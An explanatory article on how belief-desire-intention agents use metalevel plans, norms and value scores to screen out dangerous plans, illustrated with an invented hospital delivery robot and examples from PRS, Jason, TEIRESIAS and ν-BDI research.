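# Metalevel plan screening in BDI agents: rejecting dangerous plans, goals and beliefs before they are adopted

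## How a BDI agent chooses what to do

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions based on explicitly stored beliefs, goals (the "desires") and intentions. It has a library of plans that programmers wrote for particular kinds of situations, and it repeatedly chooses which plan fits the current situation. It does not usually create plans from scratch.

A BDI agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as data, so a programmer can also write plans about them, called metalevel plans. A metalevel plan can screen what the agent is about to adopt and reject a dangerous plan, a goal the agent should not pursue, or information from a doubtful source. Screening intervenes in the agent's ordinary procedure for choosing, so what it can catch depends on how that procedure runs and where it allows a metalevel plan to intervene.

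### From a theory of intention to a programming language

The BDI model began in philosophy with Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treated intentions as elements of partial plans that people fill in as they go along. In their survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan divide his account of practical reasoning into deciding what state of affairs to bring about (deliberation) and deciding how (means-ends reasoning). An intention also narrows later thinking. Someone who means to catch a flight on Sunday evening no longer weighs dinner invitations for that night. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied this to machines with limited time to reason. Their design, which they already classed as a belief-desire-intention architecture, uses existing plans largely to limit how much further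 reasoning the agent does.

By then, SRI International, a research institute in California, had a working system called the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). Georgeff and Lansky, in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), describe using it to control a robot called Flakey, which played the role of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. They objected that earlier planners worked out an entire course of action before moving, through a search whose computation grows exponentially, and kept planning however urgent the situation became. PRS instead used stored procedures and left the details of later steps open until it needed them. Flakey travelled from one room to another through a series of hallways. When a person at a keyboard simulated a fault in one of the station's jets, the robot stopped what it was doing and began diagnosing the fault.

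In 1996 Anand Rao condensed the main features of PRS into a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak. Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner describe Jason, an interpreter that runs an extended version of it. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives formal rules, exact enough to work through by hand, for what an AgentSpeak interpreter does at each step, including what it does with messages from other agents.

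### A hospital robot

The following example is invented. A hospital robot has the goal of delivering a drug to room 12. It can go through corridor B, which is fastest, or take the service lift, or hand the drug to a nurse. The nurse station has told it that corridor B is under isolation. In a notation close to AgentSpeak, the robot's program looks like this:

```
Beliefs
  holding(drug)[percept]
  working(service_lift)[percept]
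  on_duty(lee)[nurse_station]
  isolated(corridor_b)[nurse_station]

Plans
  p1:  +!deliver(Item, Room) : holding(Item)
         <- drive(corridor_b); drive(Room); !unload(Item, Room).

  p2:  +!deliver(Item, Room) : holding(Item) & working(service_lift)
         <- drive(service_lift); drive(Room); !unload(Item, Room).

  p3:  +!deliver(Item, Room) : holding(Item) & on_duty(Nurse)
         <- call(Nurse); give(Item, Nurse).
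```

A belief is a statement that the agent stores and treats as true, though it may be false. The label in square brackets gives the belief's source, here the robot's own sensors or the nurse station. A goal is a state or behaviour that the agent is to bring about, and is written with an exclamation mark in front. An event is the gain or loss of a belief or goal, which the agent may need to respond to. A plus sign marks a gain, so `+!deliver(drug, room12)` is the event of gaining the goal to deliver the drug to room 12.

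Each plan has three parts. The trigger, before the colon, is the kind of event the plan is for. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is the condition under which the plan is suitable. The body, after the arrow, is a sequence of steps. A step may be an action in the world (`drive`), a change to the agent's own beliefs, or a further goal (`!unload`, for which the robot has other plans, omitted here). Capitalized words are variables.

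An intention is a plan the agent has adopted and is carrying out, along with any subplans that plan has called. The interpreter keeps each intention as a stack, with the currently running subplan on top. PRS has the same parts under older names: a data base for beliefs, "knowledge areas" for plans, and a process stack for intentions. Its goals are somewhat richer, since Georgeff and Lansky provide operators for achieving a condition, testing for it, and keeping it true for a period of time.

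### One cycle without screening

An AgentSpeak interpreter repeats a fixed round of steps for as long as the agent runs. The rules of Vieira and colleagues define nine steps. *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2023) lists ten for Jason, because Jason processes actions in a separate step. Each round takes in at most one message and carries out at most one step of one intention.

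The interpreter starts the round by checking the agent's inbox. Every message has a sender, a kind and content. A "tell" message offers the agent a belief, and an "achieve" message asks it to adopt a goal. Before processing a message, the interpreter calls the social acceptance function (SocAcc), a yes-or-no test written by the programmer that decides from the sender, kind and content whether to accept the message. If SocAcc returns "no", the interpreter deletes the message. For a run without screening, the programmer can make SocAcc always return "yes".

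Some rounds ago, the nurse station told the robot that corridor B was isolated. The interpreter stored the belief with the sender's name attached and raised the event `+isolated(corridor_b)`. No plan in the robot's library has that trigger, so the interpreter discarded the event but kept the belief. Now the pharmacy sends an achieve message with the content `deliver(drug, room12)`, and the interpreter adds `+!deliver(drug, room12)` to its set of events.

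Next, the interpreter selects one event to deal with, using a function that the programmer supplies. Only one is waiting. It then collects the relevant plans, the plans whose trigger matches this event:

$$\mathsf{RelPlans}(ps, te) = \{(p, \theta) \mid p \in ps \ \text{and}\ \{te\} \models \mathsf{TrEv}(p)\theta\}$$

Here $ps$ is the plan library, $te$ is the selected event and $\mathsf{TrEv}(p)$ is the trigger of plan $p$. A substitution $\theta$ is a list of values for variables, and $\models$ means "entails". A plan is relevant if its trigger unifies with the event, which means that some choice of values for the variables makes the two match. All three delivery plans are relevant, with $\theta$ setting `Item` to `drug` and `Room` to `room12`. A plan with the trigger `+low(battery)` would not be relevant.

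From the relevant plans the interpreter keeps the applicable ones:

$$\mathsf{AppPlans}(bs, R) = \{(p, \theta' \circ \theta) \mid (p, \theta) \in R \ \text{and}\ bs \models \mathsf{Ctxt}(p)\theta\theta'\}$$

$R$ is the set of relevant plans, $bs$ is the agent's beliefs, and $\mathsf{Ctxt}(p)$ is the context of plan $p$. A relevant plan is applicable if its context, with the values filled in, follows from the agent's current beliefs. The second substitution, $\theta'$, supplies values for variables that the trigger did not set. Plan p3 needs this because its trigger does not mention a nurse; the belief `on_duty(lee)` sets `Nurse` to `lee`. The composition $\theta' \circ \theta$ combines both sets of values. All three plans pass this step too, but p2 would have failed if the robot had stored no belief that the service lift was working.

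(The older literature does not always keep the two words apart. Georgeff and Lansky write "relevant (i.e., applicable)" and mean a single test.)

The interpreter must now pick one of the applicable plans. According to de Silva and colleagues, many BDI languages by default choose either arbitrarily or by the order of the plans in the program, and a programmer has to rewrite part of the interpreter to change this. Suppose the robot's interpreter goes by order. Its programmer put p1 first because corridor B is the fastest route, so the interpreter picks p1.

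The chosen plan becomes an intention. Since the request came from outside, the interpreter starts a new stack with p1 as its only entry. If a plan already under way had posted the goal, p1 would have gone on top of that plan's stack. Finally, the interpreter selects an intention, again using a function the programmer can supply, and executes the next step of the plan on top. Here that step is `drive(corridor_b)`, so the interpreter passes it to the wheels and the robot sets off into the isolated corridor.

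In later rounds, the interpreter carries out the remaining steps one at a time. When the robot reaches `!unload(drug, room12)`, the interpreter posts a new event, suspends the intention, and goes through the relevant and applicable plans for unloading as it did for delivering. At the end of each round, it removes whatever has finished. It removes a goal when the plan for it completes, without separately checking that the drug is in room 12.

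No component malfunctioned in this run. The robot had the relevant belief, but a belief affects the choice of plan only if a plan's context or the function that selects among applicable plans checks it, and here neither did. The obvious repair, adding `not isolated(corridor_b)` to the context of p1, works in this case and may be enough for a robot with three plans.

However, every plan that crosses corridor B needs the same clause, including plans that other people add later. Under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, a condition negated with `not` holds whenever the agent's beliefs do not entail the statement, so a robot with no information about the isolation passes the test, just like one that believes the corridor is open. Ferrando and Cardoso also point out that the interpreter tests a context only before the plan starts, so a notice that arrives when the robot is already on its way comes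 too late for the test. A metalevel plan that applied one rule to all candidate plans would remove the repetition, but it would not by itself give the robot more information or make it check again while crossing the corridor.

### Where the agent can refuse

During the cycle, the agent can reject information when it arrives, a goal when it is posted, or a plan when the interpreter selects it.

AgentSpeak already checks incoming messages with SocAcc, and a refused message adds nothing to the agent's beliefs. In PRS, one system writes its message into another's data base, and a knowledge area in the receiver then decides how to treat it, based on the sender's reliability, the type of message, and the receiver's own beliefs, goals and intentions. The receiver therefore has a record of the message before deciding whether to accept its content. Neither design's message check covers everything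 the agent comes to believe. For example, an AgentSpeak agent's perceptions enter through a separate belief revision function outside the interpreter, which SocAcc does not check. An AgentSpeak agent can also send another agent a plan in a "tell-how" message, and the interpreter adds the plan to the receiver's library if SocAcc accepts the message.

An agent can receive a goal from a message or from the body of a running plan. An achieve message has to pass the SocAcc function, which Vieira and colleagues suggest might check whether the sender has enough power over the agent, or whether the agent wishes to do the sender a favour. Even if the message passes, the agent need not comply, since its plan for the new goal may be to drop the goal and tell the sender so. When a goal comes from a running plan, as when p1 reaches `!unload(drug, room12)`, it goes straight into the set of events without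 any check on whether the agent ought to have it. De Silva and colleagues observe that most BDI languages give no support for deliberating about whether to adopt a goal.

The third opening for a check comes after the interpreter has listed the applicable plans and before it chooses one. Most of the variables are filled in by then, and a screening rule can remove p1 from the list and leave p2 and p3. If the rule removes every plan, the agent handles the goal as it would any other failed goal. A check at this point covers only the top layer of what the agent will do. The body of p1 includes unloading the drug as a subgoal, but the interpreter has not yet chosen how the robot will do it, so the check has to run again when that subgoal comes up.

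The designer's choice among these matters a great deal for the hospital robot. If SocAcc rejects the notice from the nurse station, perhaps because the robot takes orders only from the pharmacy, the robot loses its only reason to stay out of corridor B. Refusing the delivery keeps the robot out of the corridor, but the patient in room 12 goes without the drug. If the robot refuses only p1, it can still take the lift.

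## What a metalevel plan is and what it can inspect

To refuse p1 and keep p2 and p3, the robot needs to examine all three plans before any of them starts. A metalevel plan can do this because it operates on the agent's own beliefs, goals, plans or intentions, while an object-level plan such as p1 operates on the outside world. *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) explains that both kinds use the same notation and differ only in what they operate on. An event in the world can trigger a metalevel plan, but the trigger is usually an event inside the agent: several plans are applicable at once, a goal fails, or a suspended intention becomes active again.

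Here is an invented one for the hospital robot, along with some labels for the delivery plans:

```
@p1[minutes(3), crosses(corridor_b)]
@p2[minutes(6), crosses(service_lift)]
@p3[minutes(5)]

m1:  +applicable(Plans) : more_than_one(Plans)
       <- !isolated_routes_last(Plans, Sorted); !adopt_first(Sorted).
```

When the agent learns that more than one plan is applicable, m1 moves any plan that crosses an isolated place to the end of the list and then adopts the plan at the front, so the robot takes the lift. Since m1 only changes the order, the robot could still end up in corridor B if the lift and the nurse both failed. To keep it out altogether, the agent would need a rule that removes p1 from the list.

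### Metalevel plans and context conditions

A context condition can only rule its own plan in or out. Advice about which plan to prefer is a different kind of knowledge, and researchers had drawn this distinction before PRS existed. *Meta-Rules* (Davis, 1980) describes rules about rules in TEIRESIAS, a program that helped people build expert systems, which reason from a large store of specialists' rules. Davis developed these meta-rules alongside a medical system called MYCIN, but his examples are about the stock market.

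One of Davis's ordinary rules recommends Pacific Gas and Electric stock as a long-term, low-risk investment if the economy is headed for a recession. A meta-rule adds that if the index of leading economic indicators has been climbing for months, rules that have a recession among their conditions will probably not be useful. If the recession rule itself required that the index not be rising, it would fail whenever the index rose, and the program could never detect a recession at such a time. Under the meta-rule, the program can still check for a recession, but it tries other rules first because the check takes a lot of computation and will probably find nothing. Davis calls this a judgment about a rule's utility, whereas a condition inside the rule concerns its validity. Similarly, a doctor who sees a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain checks for appendicitis first because acute porphyria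 is rare in children, but does not rule out porphyria.

A context condition in every plan is the right way to express the hospital's rule if it bans robots from isolated corridors without exception, but it is too strict if the hospital merely prefers other routes. The condition would rule out an isolated corridor even when no other route was available.

TEIRESIAS applies meta-rules just before it uses the ordinary rules. It retrieves the list of rules relevant to the current goal, runs any meta-rules for that goal, and uses the meta-rules' conclusions to sort the list. It deletes a rule only if a meta-rule concludes with certainty that the rule is useless. Meta-rules can have meta-rules of their own, to any depth. Davis found no examples of meta-rules about other meta-rules, though he did not look hard, and he specified only about a dozen meta-rules. He admits that the mechanism had "somewhat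 the character of a solution looking for a problem", because MYCIN was still small enough to try every rule.

He also compares meta-rules with a filter in PLANNER, an earlier programming language. A PLANNER programmer could attach a test to a goal to reject candidate procedures. The test checked candidates one at a time, so it could not compare them and pick the best.

TEIRESIAS finds the rules that mention a recession by reading their source code. Each function that can appear in a rule has a template giving the order of its arguments, which TEIRESIAS uses to find the relevant part of each clause. The meta-rule therefore applies to a new rule about recessions without anyone having to label it, but m1 depends on the label `crosses(corridor_b)`, which a programmer has to write and keep up to date. A version of m1 that searched the body of p1 for `drive(corridor_b)` would not need the label,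 but it would miss a plan that reaches the corridor through a subgoal, because that plan's own text does not name the route.

### Judging a whole procedure

Another simple way to choose between plans is to give each one a numerical priority and always run the plan with the highest. Georgeff and Lansky (1985), in *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge*, a report to NASA on an early version of PRS, considered this but rejected it because a plan's importance often depends on the situation and is hard to express as a number. For instance, a high priority for p1 is no longer right once someone isolates corridor B. Georgeff and Lansky preferred to state the knowledge about choosing in logical form, so that the system could reason about it.

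They also argued that the system should judge a procedure as a whole, using surgery as an example. Suppose a program has to establish whether a patient has a certain disease. It can order a series of expensive tests or have a surgeon examine the patient internally. To use invented figures, each test costs $400, each preparatory step for the operation costs $100, and the operation itself costs $20,000. A program that stores its knowledge as separate rules compares only the next steps, so it chooses the cheaper preparations each time and reaches the point of incision before it takes the $20,000 into account. No single rule represents the whole operation, so there is nowhere sensible to record its total cost. A PRS plan represents the whole procedure, so a metalevel plan can evaluate it before the first step.

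The same reasoning applies to harm. A dangerous procedure may begin with several steps that each look harmless, so a check on single actions may not detect the danger until the patient is already under anaesthetic.

To make such a judgment, a metalevel plan needs facts about the plans it compares. Georgeff and Lansky list the time, storage and money a plan is estimated to use, how critical it is (whether it is an emergency procedure, for example), and how likely it is to achieve the goal. These facts could be stored in the data base, but the programmer already knows them when writing the plan, so Georgeff and Lansky attach them to the plan and call them its information part. The labels on p1, p2 and p3 above are small information parts.

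The programmer estimates these entries in advance, so they share some of the weakness of fixed priorities. A metalevel plan can compensate by combining an entry with current beliefs, as m1 does when it checks whether the place a plan crosses is isolated, but only in circumstances its author anticipated. For p1, the programmer also has to guess the cost of unloading the drug, because the robot chooses how to unload it only later.

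### How PRS runs a metalevel plan

PRS can reason about itself because its language has expressions for the system's internal state. Georgeff and Lansky call these metalevel expressions. The expression `(goal g)` is true if g is one of the system's current goals. In the 1985 version, `(fact f)` is true if f matches a statement in the data base. The expression `(=> p)` stands for the behaviour of placing the statement p in the data base.

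Even object-level plans contain a little metalevel knowledge. Every PRS plan has an invocation condition, which combines the roles of AgentSpeak's trigger and context, and programmers write it with `goal` and `fact`. Georgeff and Lansky class this condition as a form of metalevel knowledge because it governs when to use a procedure. Knowing what a procedure achieves is not enough to decide when to use it since, as they point out, blowing up a fuel tank is one way to reduce the pressure in it.

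Choosing among applicable plans raised a problem of timing. The list of applicable plans does not exist until the interpreter is partway through its cycle, so a metalevel plan that depends on the list cannot start with the others. Ingrand and Georgeff solved this by having the interpreter write the list into the data base as a belief, `(soak x)`, and then check whether the new belief triggers anything. If the hospital robot ran on PRS and m1 responded to this belief, the cycle would go as follows:

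1. The goal to deliver the drug arrives. Three plans apply, and the interpreter records `(soak (p1 p2 p3))`.
2. This belief triggers m1. The interpreter replaces the old list with `(soak (m1))`, while m1 keeps the old list as the value of its variable `Plans`.
3. No further plan responds. The interpreter returns to the last list that had anything in it and picks a plan from it at random. Only m1 is there, so m1 becomes an intention and runs.
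4. m1 sorts the three delivery plans and adopts p2.

Without m1, the interpreter would find nothing new after step 1 and would pick at random from p1, p2 and p3. So if a programmer makes a mistake in a screening plan's trigger and the plan never fires, PRS chooses as if the plan did not exist, without halting or raising an alarm.

When two metalevel plans respond at once, the interpreter has to choose between them too. Ingrand and Georgeff considered picking one at random or giving them fixed priorities, but decided to let further metalevel plans choose, just as m1 chooses among delivery plans. The process ends when no more plans respond. The interpreter of the 1985 system does not distinguish between levels, and a metalevel plan may even reason about itself.

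Metalevel plans in PRS can work on goals as well as on plans. If the system has a goal to achieve both $p$ and $q$ and no plan for the combination, a metalevel plan can split it up using this rule from the 1985 report:

$$\frac{(P_1)(!p)\ \wedge\ (P_2)(!q)\ \wedge\ (P_2)(\#p)}{(P_1;P_2)\,(!(p\wedge q))}$$

Here $(P)(\sigma)$ means that every successful run of plan $P$ satisfies $\sigma$. $!$ stands for achieving a condition, $\#$ for preserving it, and $P_1;P_2$ for running $P_1$ and then $P_2$. In words, if $P_1$ achieves $p$, and $P_2$ achieves $q$ without disturbing $p$, then running $P_1$ and then $P_2$ achieves both.

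### Deliberating about deliberation

The designers of PRS wanted metalevel plans to help the system choose well when time was short. For example, Georgeff and Lansky expected PRS to decide when it had no time for further reasoning and had to act at once. Screening out dangerous plans is a later use of metalevel plans.

The early work's notion of safety concerned the order of tasks. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand apply PRS to malfunctions in the space shuttle's reaction control system, the jets that control its attitude. In one simulated fault, a pressure sensor on a propellant tank jams at 170 psi while a second sensor on the same tank correctly reads 245. The low reading sets off an alarm, and one PRS agent requests the true pressure from another. If the second agent answered immediately, it would average the two readings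 and report 207.

A metalevel plan called Meta Selector prevents this. It runs whenever more than one plan is applicable and puts plans marked as "safety handlers" first. The plan that looks for faulty sensors has this mark, so the agent identifies the jammed sensor before it reports 245, and the other agent concludes that the alarm was false. Meta Selector doesn't reject any plans, and the unmarked ones still run afterwards.

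Because metalevel reasoning takes time, Georgeff and Ingrand's *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* describes a compromise in which the interpreter makes quick, fixed default decisions. Metalevel plans override these defaults where better knowledge is available, though the decision then takes longer. How often this happens depends on the plans' invocation conditions. An agent whose metalevel plans start often is cautious and spends more of its time deciding, while an agent whose metalevel plans seldom start is bold.

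The agent can still notice what is going on around it while it deliberates. PRS checks for new events after every primitive action (a step it can perform directly), including the primitive actions inside a metalevel plan. Let $p$ be the longest time that a primitive action takes, $n$ the largest number of events per second, and $t$ the time the interpreter needs to find the applicable plans for one event. During a delay of $\Delta_R$ seconds at most $n\Delta_R$ events arrive, and each costs $t$ seconds, so the longest delay before the system notices an event is

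$$\Delta_R = p + n\,\Delta_R\,t, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \Delta_R = \frac{p}{1-nt}, \quad\text{provided } nt<1.$$

With invented values of $p=0.5$ and $t=0.05$, the delay is at most one second at ten events per second and at most five seconds at 18. At 20 events per second, the delay has no upper limit.

Ingrand and Georgeff concede that they can give no general limit on the time PRS takes to respond to an event it has noticed, because a metalevel plan may deliberate for any length of time. They suggest two remedies. The programmer can permit only decision procedures that finish within a fixed time, or can write a metalevel plan that acts as a scheduler, able to interrupt all other tasks and itself subject to a strict time limit. Without one of these, a robot that ran a long risk calculation for every route could detect someone stepping in front of it and hit them before it had worked out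 how to react. Adding another level of plans to decide whether the calculation is worth doing saves time only if deciding is faster than calculating.

The shuttle tests give some reason for optimism, since PRS handled the simulated faults faster than astronauts or mission controllers could have. But the tests used only one set of metalevel plans in one application. Ingrand and Georgeff had not yet compared different metalevel strategies, and they call the wider usefulness of their own an untested conjecture.

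### A metalevel plan in Jason

Jason has no counterpart to the `soak` belief. Programmers normally change how a Jason agent chooses by replacing its selection functions in Java, the interpreter's language: `selectEvent` for events, `selectOption` for applicable plans and `selectIntention` for intentions. The `selectOption` function receives all the applicable plans with their variables filled in, so it could apply the same test as m1. Unlike m1, it has no trigger or context of its own, other plans cannot interrupt it or choose an alternative to it, and the agent's reasoning pauses until it returns.

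A monitor outside the agent has less information than a metalevel plan. If it sees only the commands sent to the robot's wheels, it can block `drive(corridor_b)`, but it has no information about the goal of delivering a drug or about p2, which would also achieve that goal. It therefore cannot send the robot to the lift instead. Its advantage is that the agent's own plans cannot easily change it.

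Cranefield and Dignum (2019), in *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, wrote a metalevel plan for Jason. They accept that modifying the interpreter instead would give faster execution, but this requires detailed knowledge of its code and a programming style less suited to reasoning about goals.

Cranefield and Dignum's example is a simulated care robot that has to wake a patient. Its three plans, in order, are to talk to him, shake him, or open the curtains. Talking does not work, so the robot shakes him awake. This puts him in a bad mood, and he later reads the newspaper with the robot for only 20 units of time instead of 40. Cranefield and Dignum give the robot a social practice, a routine that people share and have expectations about, in this case a morning routine. The robot stores it as beliefs about the routine's conditions (being at home before a certain hour, with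 coffee pods, pills and a newspaper subscription) and its landmarks, which are states to reach in a partial order. One landmark is that the patient is awake, and its associated action is opening the curtains.

The robot has a goal called `metaDeliberate`. The plan for it runs at regular intervals, and Jason does not interleave its steps with those of other plans. It intervenes in the choice of a wake-up plan like this:

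1. It checks which social practice has all its conditions met, and stores a belief that the morning routine is now active.
2. The new belief triggers a second plan, which suspends any intention the robot already has to wake the patient. This plan also adds a temporary plan ahead of the existing wake-up plans, so that if the robot adopts the same goal again from elsewhere, it suspends that intention too.
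3. A third plan searches the robot's wake-up plans, and the plans for their subgoals, for a route that includes opening the curtains.
4. It passes this route to a metainterpreter, an interpreter for the agent language written in that same language, which follows the route directly. The robot opens the curtains without trying to talk to the patient or shake him.
5. Once the patient is awake, the robot marks the suspended intentions as successful, removes the temporary plan, and moves on to the coffee and the pills.

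The robot now behaves differently even though nobody has edited its three wake-up plans. The evidence comes from one simulated scenario. Cranefield and Dignum leave more elaborate scenarios, and comparisons with agents that have no social practices, for future work.

The search in step 3 looks further ahead than m1 because it follows subgoals down to a set depth. But it checks context conditions only for the top-level plans, because the robot generally cannot know what the world will be like when it reaches the lower ones. It also stops once it finds one route containing the target action, whereas a search meant to exclude a dangerous action would have to examine every route the robot might take. Jason also had no operation that let these plans take apart the body of another plan, so Cranefield and Dignum had to write one in Java.

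### What a metalevel plan can change

Besides inspecting, the care robot's metalevel plans suspend intentions, add and remove plans, and write beliefs. PRS gives its metalevel plans similar powers. In 1985, Georgeff and Lansky warned that if the metalevel had "unfettered access" to the data base, it could add and delete arbitrary facts, and the result could be catastrophic. They asked what restrictions would keep its changes consistent with the object-level plans, and left this as an open problem. In the later system that Georgeff and Ingrand describe, a primitive action may still operate directly on the agent's beliefs, goals or intentions.

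Suppose the hospital robot has a second metalevel plan that deletes old notices from the database, and this plan deletes `isolated(corridor_b)` while the isolation is still in force. At the next delivery, m1 works as intended but finds no plan that crosses an isolated place. It leaves p1 at the front of the list, and the robot enters corridor B.

A designer could let metalevel plans read everything but write only facts about the agent itself, such as the order of its candidate plans. m1 could still work under this rule. The rule would be hard to enforce in PRS, because PRS keeps facts about corridors and facts about plans in the same database, and its interpreter does not distinguish metalevel plans from other plans. The designer would first have to add that distinction.

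## Rejecting a candidate plan

The metalevel plan m1 ranks the applicable plans but leaves all of them available, including p1. A robot that must stay out of corridor B needs a veto, which removes a plan from the set so that the agent cannot choose it, however poor the alternatives are.

### Removing plans from the set

Let $A$ be the set of applicable plans with their variables filled in, and let $bs$ be the agent's beliefs. A veto leaves the permitted set

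$$\mathsf{Perm}(bs, A) = A \setminus \{\,p \in A \mid bs \models \mathsf{forbidden}(p)\,\}$$

These are the applicable plans minus those for which the agent can derive that they are forbidden. To derive it, the agent needs a rule. One is enough for the hospital robot, with `:-` read as "if":

```
forbidden(P) :- crosses(P, Place) & isolated(Place).
```

The robot believes `isolated(corridor_b)`, and p1 has the label `crosses(corridor_b)`, so p1 is forbidden. Nothing forbids p2 or p3, so the permitted set is {p2, p3}, and the robot chooses p2, the lift, because it comes first. Once the robot drops the belief that the corridor is isolated, it can no longer derive that p1 is forbidden, so p1 is back in the permitted set at the next delivery.

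A metalevel plan can apply the rule:

```
m2:  +applicable(Plans) : true
       <- !remove_forbidden(Plans, Permitted); !choose_from(Permitted).
```

The context of m1 requires more than one applicable plan, since a single plan needs no ranking. The context of m2 is different because m2 is a veto. If m2 had the same context as m1, it would not run when p1 was the only plan left, and the interpreter would adopt p1 unchecked.

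A penalty in a scoring system, however large, does not veto a plan. Suppose p1 scores 10 for speed, p2 scores 7 and p3 scores 6. If p1 loses 2 points for crossing an isolated place, it still wins with 8. If it loses 4, the robot chooses p2 and takes the lift, but a bonus added later for urgent deliveries by the fastest route can put p1 first again. Even a penalty of a million only ranks p1 last, so the robot will still choose it when there is no other plan.

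### When the agent has no information

The formula above allows a plan unless the agent can show that it is forbidden. A stricter rule keeps a plan only if the agent can show that it is safe:

$$\mathsf{Perm}'(bs, A) = \{\,p \in A \mid bs \models \mathsf{safe}(p)\,\}$$

Suppose the robot counts a route as safe if it believes that every place on the route is open. The two rules then treat p1 as follows:

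| What the robot believes about corridor B | Allowed unless forbidden | Forbidden unless safe |
|---|---|---|
| It is isolated | p1 removed | p1 removed |
| It is open | p1 kept | p1 kept |
| Neither | p1 kept | p1 removed |

The two rules give different results only in the last row, where the notice from the nurse station never arrives. In that case, the robot enters the corridor under the first rule but stays out under the second.

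The second rule, however, also rejects p2, because the robot believes that the service lift is working but has no belief about whether the lift is open to robots carrying drugs between wards. To get any deliveries done, the hospital would have to supply a belief about every place on every route and keep them up to date.

A programmer can also easily write the strict rule wrongly. Plan p3 has no `crosses` label, so "every place on its route is open" is true of p3 because no places are listed. The same would happen with a new plan if the programmer forgot to add the label. If the programmer defines `safe(P)` as `not forbidden(P)`, the strict rule turns back into the lenient one, because `not` succeeds whenever the agent lacks the information.

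Neither rule protects against a false belief. If the robot wrongly believes that corridor B is open, both keep p1.

### Norms

*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, describes ν-BDI, an architecture that stores rules, such as those of a hospital, as norms. These norms are explicit obligations and prohibitions that the agent can reason about. Each norm has an activation condition and an expiry condition, and it can restrict the values of the variables in an action.

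This last feature lets the agent reject one way of carrying out a plan and keep the others. In an earlier system by Meneguzzi and Luck, the agent suppressed plans in its library that would break a prohibition, but a norm could refer only to one specific instance of a plan or to all its instances. Suppose p1 had a variable for the corridor, `drive(X)`. A ν-BDI norm against `drive(X)` while X is isolated would rule out the plan for corridor B but leave it available for corridor C.

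The test case of Meneguzzi and colleagues is a flood. Area 1 is a high-risk area, and areas 2 to 5 are not. The agent's plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area, and deploy emergency workers to it from a third. Two norms apply:

- Nobody may evacuate people into an unsafe area. This prohibition starts when the area becomes unsafe and ends when it is safe again.
- Once a high-risk area is clear of people, the agent must deploy emergency services to it from a nearby area, which for area 1 means area 2, 3 or 4. This obligation ends when area 1 is secure.

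The area that sends the workers must have a higher number than the area that receives the evacuees, which leaves six ways to fill in the plan's variables. Before choosing one, the agent simulates each by applying the listed effects of each action to a copy of its beliefs and updating which norms are in force after every action. At the start, the agent has no belief that area 2 is unsafe. But isolating an area is listed as making the next area unsafe, so the prohibition comes into force after the first step and the second step may break it. A check against only the agent's current beliefs would have missed the possible violation.

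The agent then scores each option $p$:

$$\mathsf{utility}(p) = \mathsf{base}(p) + f\,w_f - v\,w_v$$

Here $f$ and $v$ are the numbers of norms that the option fulfils and violates, and $w_f$ and $w_v$ are their weights. The base utility is what the agent gains by achieving its goals. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, Meneguzzi and colleagues get these results:

| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
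|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and deploys workers from area 4. The four options that score 0 show a weakness of counting, because moving people into an unsafe area gets the same score as moving them somewhere safe and sending help from one area too far away.

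The winning option, deploying from area 4, would send nobody, because the only emergency worker in the agent's beliefs, Lee, is in area 3. It still gets a full score because the norm is about the action of deploying, and the agent checks for that action by finding its name in the plan. ν-BDI also allows norms about states of the world, and with an obligation to make area 1 secure, the agent would have checked the plan's result instead.

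The formula as it stands ranks plans, but Meneguzzi and colleagues note that a ν-BDI agent could instead block plans that violate norms. If the base utility and $w_f$ are both 0, any violation makes the total negative, so the agent can discard a plan as soon as its simulation finds one. They are wary of doing this everywhere, because breaking a norm is sometimes the only way to achieve a goal. Their example is a team of rescue vehicles that finds a critically ill survivor and may have to break its traffic rules to get there.

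The simulation assumes that every action succeeds and that no other plan runs at the same time. If it reaches a subgoal that the agent has no applicable plan for, it records that nothing happens and continues, so a gap in the plan library looks harmless. Meneguzzi and colleagues say the computation required stays within reasonable bounds, but they give no run times and leave a detailed analysis for later.

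### Values and preferences

Norms suit requirements that someone can state as a rule, but a care robot often has to weigh matters of degree, such as a patient's health against their enjoyment of a meal. In *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot chooses a meal for an elderly person by considering four values: desire, health, wealth and sustainability.

The programmer labels plans with their effects on these values. Eating pizza lowers health by 5, for example, and eating toast lowers it by 10. Each value $v$ has a target $T(v)$ and a current level $S(v)$, which falls over time if nothing promotes it. The robot picks the course of action that minimises

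$$\sum_{v} \mathsf{sal}(v,g)\,\bigl(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\bigr)^2$$

where $\mathsf{sal}(v,g)$ is how much the value matters for the goal $g$. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. A constraint solver, a program that finds the best choice satisfying a set of conditions, looks at the whole tree of goals and plans before the robot takes its first step, so it can take the price of a pizza into account while the robot is still choosing what to serve.

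The meal problem came to 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver needed 0.2324 seconds on average over ten runs. In the main test all four values matter equally, the targets are all 100, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is pizza from the local shop, which changes the four levels by +20, −3, −20 and +8.5. (The health figure assumes a 50% chance of weather good enough to walk to the shop.)

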